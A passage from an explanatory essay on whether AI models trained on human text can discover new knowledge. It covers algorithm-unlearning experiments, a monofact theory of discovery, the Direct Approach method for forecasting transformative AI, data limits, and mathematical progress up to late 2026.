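| Strassen | Multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
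| Hierholzer | Finds a route that uses every link once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

The models mostly recovered algorithms with a simple structure or a simple central idea. On a programming website's difficulty scale, at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated at level 2 or 3, but none recovered any of the six rated at level 4 or higher.

The Moore vote is the exception among the easier algorithms. The program keeps one candidate and a counter. When the counter is at 0, it takes the next item as the new candidate. It adds 1 when an item matches the candidate and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. In the list A, B, A, C, A, the B cancels the first A, the C cancels the second, and the last A is the answer. The program takes only a few lines, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it correctly every time when given a step-by-step description. Without the description, none of its attempts used the idea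 of letting different items cancel each other out.

### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as approximate upper limits on what the models could have invented without having read about the algorithms. Unlearning probably leaves behind some knowledge, which should help the models. After unlearning, 28% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers to test questions about Dijkstra's algorithm still revealed some knowledge of it, so the model's success in 55.5% of trials may be partly due to memory. The models had also read about related algorithms, and the prompt told them what efficiency to aim for, whereas Dijkstra had no assurance that a fast method existed.

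But unlearning can also damage a model in ways that leaving the algorithm out of its training would not. Gemma-4-12B scored 82.2% on a mathematics competition before unlearning. It scored 53.3% after unlearning the Hungarian algorithm, which matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and 45.6% after unlearning an algorithm for reversing a text-compression step. It recovered neither algorithm, but this could be due to the damage as much as to a lack of inventiveness. Training a model not to mention an idea might also make it avoid the idea in its own reasoning.

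The researchers reply that they trained the models only to avoid answering questions about the algorithms, not to avoid solving problems with them, and that step-by-step hints restored most of the lost performance. The recovery is good evidence that the models could still program, but weaker evidence that they could search for ideas as well as before, since a model given the steps doesn't have to search for them. The upper limit seems more trustworthy for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose other scores fell by only about 4 to 6 points on average.

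Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder intervention, in which they left the weights unchanged and only stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name. Across four models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, this lowered the recovery rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points. A model that was deriving an algorithm from the problem would hardly need its name, so the models must often have used the name to recall the rest.

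Feedback on failed attempts raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5% of trials to 30.1% when it diagnosed its own failures, and to 36.6% when a stronger model diagnosed them. But it recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases. The feedback made it better at finishing solutions it could already find.

### Facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical theory of discovery. The theory starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species seen. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%, because any of the 100 birds could have arrived last, and 20 of them would still have been the first of their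 species.

The same reasoning applies to statements in a training set. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a fact that appears in only one document a monofact. If 20% of the documents state a monofact, about 20% of further documents would state a fact that the set doesn't contain.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this estimate to explain why language models make things up. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for statements that were not in its training data. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly everything new it writes will be false, so discovery is practically impossible under these assumptions.

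Uzunoglu and colleagues change one assumption by supposing that existing knowledge makes some unseen statements plausible, which they call the frontier. Each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The model makes on average one false statement for each discovery if every statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10%.

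The theory also limits the expected probability D that the model's next statement is a discovery:

α(1 − ρ)(μ − e₁) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + e₂)

Here μ is the share of monofacts, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. The error terms e₁ and e₂ are small if the model is well calibrated, the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. If we ignore the error terms and set μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 6% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

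The bounds do not help much with Hassabis's test. They take the frontier as given, so they can't show whether general relativity was on the frontier of physics in 1911 or how plausible the text of that time made it. They also give every unseen truth equal weight, whether it is a new law of nature or the formula of one more compound.

### New materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory on materials. They trained two models to give a crystal's exact formula from a list of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal's structure that did not reveal its composition. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models had earlier knowledge cutoffs.

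They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. Since water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, for example, neither would count if both were in the training set. With 16 attempts per question, the model gpt-oss-20b gave these percentages of correct formulas:

| Share of examples with a combination seen once | With crystal structure | Without |
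|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 15.3 |
| 100% | 27.8 | 20.6 |

More one-off combinations led to more discoveries, but most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The model also found over a fifth of the formulas when no combination appeared just once in the training set. If the share of one-off combinations were the μ of the theory, the upper limit in that case would consist only of the error term. One explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of chemistry in pretraining, which the share doesn't measure. The experiment also differs from the theory in what it counts, because a formula that appears only once in the training set isn't a monofact if another material contains the same elements. The results support a general link between rare examples and discovery better than they support the theory's formula.

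When the researchers held the number of different combinations fixed, discoveries still increased with the share that appeared only once. This ruled out the simpler explanation that sets with more one-off combinations are just more varied. The link disappeared when the model went through the same examples three or five times in the second stage of training. This repetition also made the model less well calibrated when many combinations appeared only once.

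As the theory predicts, a higher share of one-off combinations led the model to write more new formulas, both discoveries and false statements. The researchers saw this on materials they had held back from the 2024 database.

In a second experiment, the model was given a sequence of 200 DNA letters and had to propose a single change that would give the sequence a specified level of activity in three types of human cell. Discoveries again rose steadily with the share of unusual sequences in the training set. A model trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and its results on them didn't depend on how many unusual sequences it was trained on. When the researchers mixed DNA examples with materials examples, a higher share of unusual DNA sequences generally improved results on materials.

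The date cutoff in the materials test may not have kept out all later knowledge. In the second stage, the models learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, after the test formulas had become public. However, the upward trend had already appeared after the first stage, before the models saw any of that reasoning. The larger limitation is that someone had already chosen the elements, structure and properties, so the model only had to fill in the formula. Even so, it found correct answers that were not in its training set.

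### Can induction and deduction produce a new hypothesis?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the kind of step that led to general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get the result. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases and results. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. He thinks language models are good at induction and quickly improving at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

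He first argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no errors to correct. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, as the theory requires. Only Mercury's orbit was slightly off, and astronomers explained this with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. The discrepancy takes more than a thousand years to grow as large as the one that made Kepler give up a circular orbit for Mars. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have gained little by rebuilding physics. It might well have added Vulcan instead, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes anything simpler.

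Deduction couldn't have supplied the starting assumptions of general relativity either, because it has to begin from assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and that it might even notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light. He thinks Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, and that AI will need models that simulate the physical world to do the same.

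The point about prediction errors holds for training. Correcting such a small error would hardly lower the loss on any text, so training would not build general relativity into a model's weights. But Einstein found the theory by reasoning, without such an error signal, and a trained model can also reason without changing its weights. Zahavy says Einstein was motivated by the conflict between Newton's action at a distance and the new theory of electromagnetic fields, and texts of the time discussed that conflict. Whether a model could get from there to the right assumptions depends on how well it reasons, which can't be determined from the size of the error in Mercury's orbit.

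Zahavy's claim that models lack any mechanism for abduction looks too strong. He defines abduction to include working back from a rule and a result to the case that explains them. The models in the materials experiment did something close to this when they inferred a crystal's formula from its structure and properties. Frontier models trained with RL have also contributed to new mathematical results. Zahavy's claim is more plausible if he means only that models lack a mechanism for coming up with new rules or basic concepts.

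The results on forgotten algorithms fit this narrower claim fairly well. The models often failed to find the central idea but could usually carry it out once someone had described it, as Zahavy would expect. But a model with no ability to form new ideas should have recovered nothing, and these models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. Zahavy could answer that the models had not fully forgotten those 11, and the experiment can't rule this out. None of these experiments compares models trained only on text with models that can simulate the physical world, so they provide no evidence for his proposed remedy.

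A model with a cutoff before 1907 could test Zahavy's distinction between the idea and the derivation, if it were strong enough and had read the physics of its time in German as well as English. Researchers could ask it for a new theory of gravity, then add Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity to the prompt and ask again. If it succeeded only the second time, Zahavy would be right that the missing part was the idea.

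## What can be forecast about models trained on human text?

Models trained only on old text are still too weak to show how capable training on human writing can make a system. Forecasters therefore have to reason from the training task or extrapolate from models trained on nearly all available text. They disagree partly because some are forecasting what pretraining alone can do, while others are forecasting what developers can build on top of it.

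### Sutskever's two interviews

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever thought it could. He said that predicting people's words well means understanding what produced them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a good enough model could therefore work out what someone with far greater insight than any living person would do, and that a user could ask for that. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

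Sutskever's claim goes further than Yudkowsky's argument, which shows only that superhuman skill would lower the loss on some texts. Sutskever expects the model to extrapolate to a person who wrote none of its training text, so the loss never directly rewards it for predicting that person correctly. On some Atari games, models played better when asked for scores above any in their data, but changing the rating in ChessGPT's prompt barely changed its play. Models can extrapolate a little beyond their data, but "a pretty decent degree" is too vague to show how much further Sutskever expected them to go.

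Even in 2023, Sutskever thought it quite likely that artificial general intelligence would take a somewhat different form, and he expected the training text to run out one day. He had become more doubtful about scale by November 2025, when Patel interviewed him again in *Ilya Sutskever*. He called the data "very clearly finite" and did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

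Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first.

The two interviews are compatible. In 2023 he described what a sufficiently good predictor could do, and in 2025 he doubted that more of the same training would produce one.

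Yann LeCun said shortly before he left Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not be enough to reach even human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He favors systems that learn abstract models of the world from sights and sounds as well as words, and that act and learn from the consequences.

### The case for experience

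In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), both longtime reinforcement learning researchers, accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields, and they expect most future progress to come from systems that learn by acting.

One of their reasons is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. Another is that existing human data doesn't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. They also argue that a system rewarded by human judges cannot discover strategies that those judges underrate, and that rewards should instead come from measured results, such as exam scores for a language tutor or the strength of a new material.

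Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. They describe it as the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The argument about human judges is strong wherever many people share a mistake. The argument about missing breakthroughs is weaker, because a theorem that appears in no book can still follow from published axioms. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. In their view, people needed experiments to get past each way of thinking. But a system can also reason from results that people have already recorded,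 as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit.

Transformer reports that Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence without imitating human data. This is a bolder bet than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. Byrnes also thinks imitation is not enough, because he doubts that a model with frozen weights can keep learning.

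### Telling a model's text from a person's

None of these forecasts specifies how low the loss would have to be. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to calculate this with a method they later called the Direct Approach. They start with a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it.

An ideal judge knows the probability of each token under both hypotheses. If human writers would use the next word 30% of the time and the model 25% of the time, seeing that word multiplies the odds in favour of a human by 1.2. The logarithms of these factors add up. On text that people wrote, the average gain per token is exactly the model's excess loss, so

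tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / excess loss in nats

With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, a judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about 4.6/0.01, or 460 tokens. At 0.1 nats, the judge needs about 46. By the same relationship, Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* states that halving the excess loss doubles the time a model can last in such a test. Barnett and Besiroglu require only 90% confidence, and their formula gives about 176 tokens at 0.01 nats, after allowing for the times when the judge stops at the wrong answer.

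Human judges miss most of this evidence, so the method divides the logarithm of each factor by a "slowdown". With a slowdown of 50, the 460 tokens become 23,000, or about four scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurement of the slowdown, but they proposed an experiment to measure it, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The experiment would also test whether the slowdown is the same for different kinds of text, as the method assumes.

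Another difficulty is that excess loss measures the judge's progress on human text, while a user reads the model's text. Suppose a model matches human writers perfectly except for a 1-in-1,000 chance, at each token, of writing something no person would write. Its excess loss is only 0.001 nats. At that rate, the judge would need about 4,600 tokens of human text to reach 100 to 1, but a judge reading the model's output would see the first giveaway after about 1,000 tokens on average.

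### From a loss to a date

The next step is to estimate how much computation a given excess loss requires. Barnett and Besiroglu use the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of several hundred training runs in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the entropy floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If developers divide their computation optimally between a larger model and more text, the excess loss falls roughly as the computation to the power of −0.15. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 90 times as much computation. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would take between 10³² and 10³³ operations, compared with about 10²⁵ for the largest training run of 2023.

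Epoch AI, the research institute where both worked, turned this into a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its threshold was the automation of science. In a poll, its staff put the slowdown at about 53, with a range from 10 to 290. They thought a model's text would have to pass as an expert's for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. An average scientific paper has about 5,600. The forecast then adds trends in algorithms, hardware and spending.

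With its default settings, Epoch AI's forecast gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median year of 2029. Epoch AI says these figures are not its authors' overall view. The list of changes to the forecast ends in March 2024, before models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length appeared, so the forecast is best read as an estimate from that time.

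The dates depend heavily on the guesses. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, tried other plausible values for the slowdown and the required length, and some moved the median date decades later. Epoch researchers had found that DeepMind's published formula did not fit DeepMind's own data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into an older version of the forecast, the dates moved earlier.

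This sensitivity is unsurprising, since the method extends a curve over many orders of magnitude to an excess loss far too small to measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues allow the entropy floor a range of 0.074 nats per byte. For tokens of about 4.8 characters, that is roughly 0.35 nats per token, or 35 times the excess loss in the example.

### Why the estimate is meant as an upper bound

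Passing for a human expert is supposed to be sufficient for competence but not necessary. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a collection of code. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, that should be enough to show that the AI can program. But an AI could also program well in an obviously nonhuman style, just as a Go program can beat everyone with moves that no person would play. Developers may find more efficient ways to build a competent system than copying people this closely.

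Because of this, Epoch AI lowers its estimates. On a logarithmic scale, it reduces each estimate's distance from 10²⁵ operations to five sevenths of the original, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI chose this fraction by judgement rather than deriving it from the theory.

The estimate is an upper bound only if indistinguishable text implies competence, and even a perfect predictor could produce such text without being competent. A base model can report that a museum was closed when nobody has gone there. Similarly, a perfect predictor could make up a plausible melting point for a new alloy, and a judge who saw only the text could not tell it from a measurement. The predictor might still reason as coherently as a scientist, but it would need a laboratory to do the job.

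The slowdown also means that the formula can pass a model that nearly always gets the decisive step of a proof wrong. Suppose the model gives the right token at that step a probability 148 times too low. On seeing the human version of the step, an ideal judge's odds shift by a factor of 148, but the odds of a judge with a slowdown of 50 shift by a factor of only about 1.1. A real mathematician would check that step first, so a single slowdown for all kinds of evidence is a poor description of expert judgement. It also has the odd effect that worse judges lead to an earlier forecast date.

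Even perfect imitation of scientific papers would mostly produce modest results, because that is what most papers report.

### How much text is left?

The Chinchilla formula also gives the amount of text needed to reach a given excess loss. For 0.01 nats, it gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ tokens when computation is divided optimally between model size and data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, with a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Reaching 0.01 nats would therefore take more than 800 times the central estimate. The paper projects that developers will have used the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

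A larger model cannot make up the whole difference. By the formula, even an infinitely large model trained once on the full 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens would keep an excess loss of about 0.036 nats, and the ideal judge would need about 127 tokens, instead of 460, to reach odds of 100 to 1. Better training methods could change the constants, and the estimate leaves out private documents, images and video. But Epoch AI's forecast of dates puts no limit on the supply of text, so it is optimistic about pretraining alone.

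Developers can train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. If they train a model on its own output without selecting from it, they should expect no improvement, because the model's probabilities already give the lowest expected loss on that text. Rare knowledge can even disappear. A fact that appears in one in a million of the model's passages has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100,000. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that successive models trained on their predecessors' output lost rare content in this way.

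Selecting which synthetic data to train on changes this. AlphaProof's 100 million new proofs were useful because a program had checked them, and they outnumbered the human proofs a thousand to one. The data can also come from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve more problems by training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Silver and Sutton argue that a learner will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating data, so the data have to improve as the learner does. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests makes this fairly easy. No program can check whether a museum was closed last Tuesday or what a writer was hiding, so synthetic data are less likely to replace human text on such subjects.

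### The record to October 2026

The clearest results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two scores are not strictly comparable because of the corrections, but the corrections can hardly explain such a large rise.

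Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so a perfect score does not require going beyond human knowledge, although few people could answer questions from so many specialties. In October 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reported a result that bears more directly on the supposed ceiling. Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how many of the results are new and important. Any proofs that are both correct and new will not have been in any model's training text.

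Progress in 2026 was also faster than some careful forecasters expected. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. By early March, that forecast looked too conservative. The newsletter had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. It later described this prediction as wrong, and then described the case as more ambiguous.

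Older forecasts have had the same trouble. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the main rival to the Direct Approach, estimated the computation needed from comparisons with the brain and centred its forecast on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers that date no longer plausible and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The Direct Approach's median of 2029 now looks more plausible, but this doesn't show that its reasoning was right, because much of the recent progress came from RL and longer reasoning at answer time, which its scaling law leaves out.

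Not all of the evidence points towards earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that AI still struggles to run a business, and that letting models compute for longer before they answer has helped less than people believed. Running a business also offers far fewer quick, reliable checks than writing a proof does.

In mathematics, these results are strong evidence against the view that a system built from human text must level off near human ability. They are much less relevant to forecasts that contain the words "alone" or "just". LeCun can reply that RL is more than scaling, and Silver and Sutton can reply that the progress came from the kind of trial and error they recommended. Silver and Sutton's forecast has been fairly accurate in this respect, although learning from a proof checker is very different from the years of continuous real-world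 experience they had in mind. Demis Hassabis, quoted by Transformer, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

Models still depend heavily on pretraining. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming to RL, but most of what the models know to pretraining. RL can reward only answers that a model sometimes produces, and a network that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Measuring how much of GPT-6 Astra's mathematical ability existed before RL would require testing its base model.
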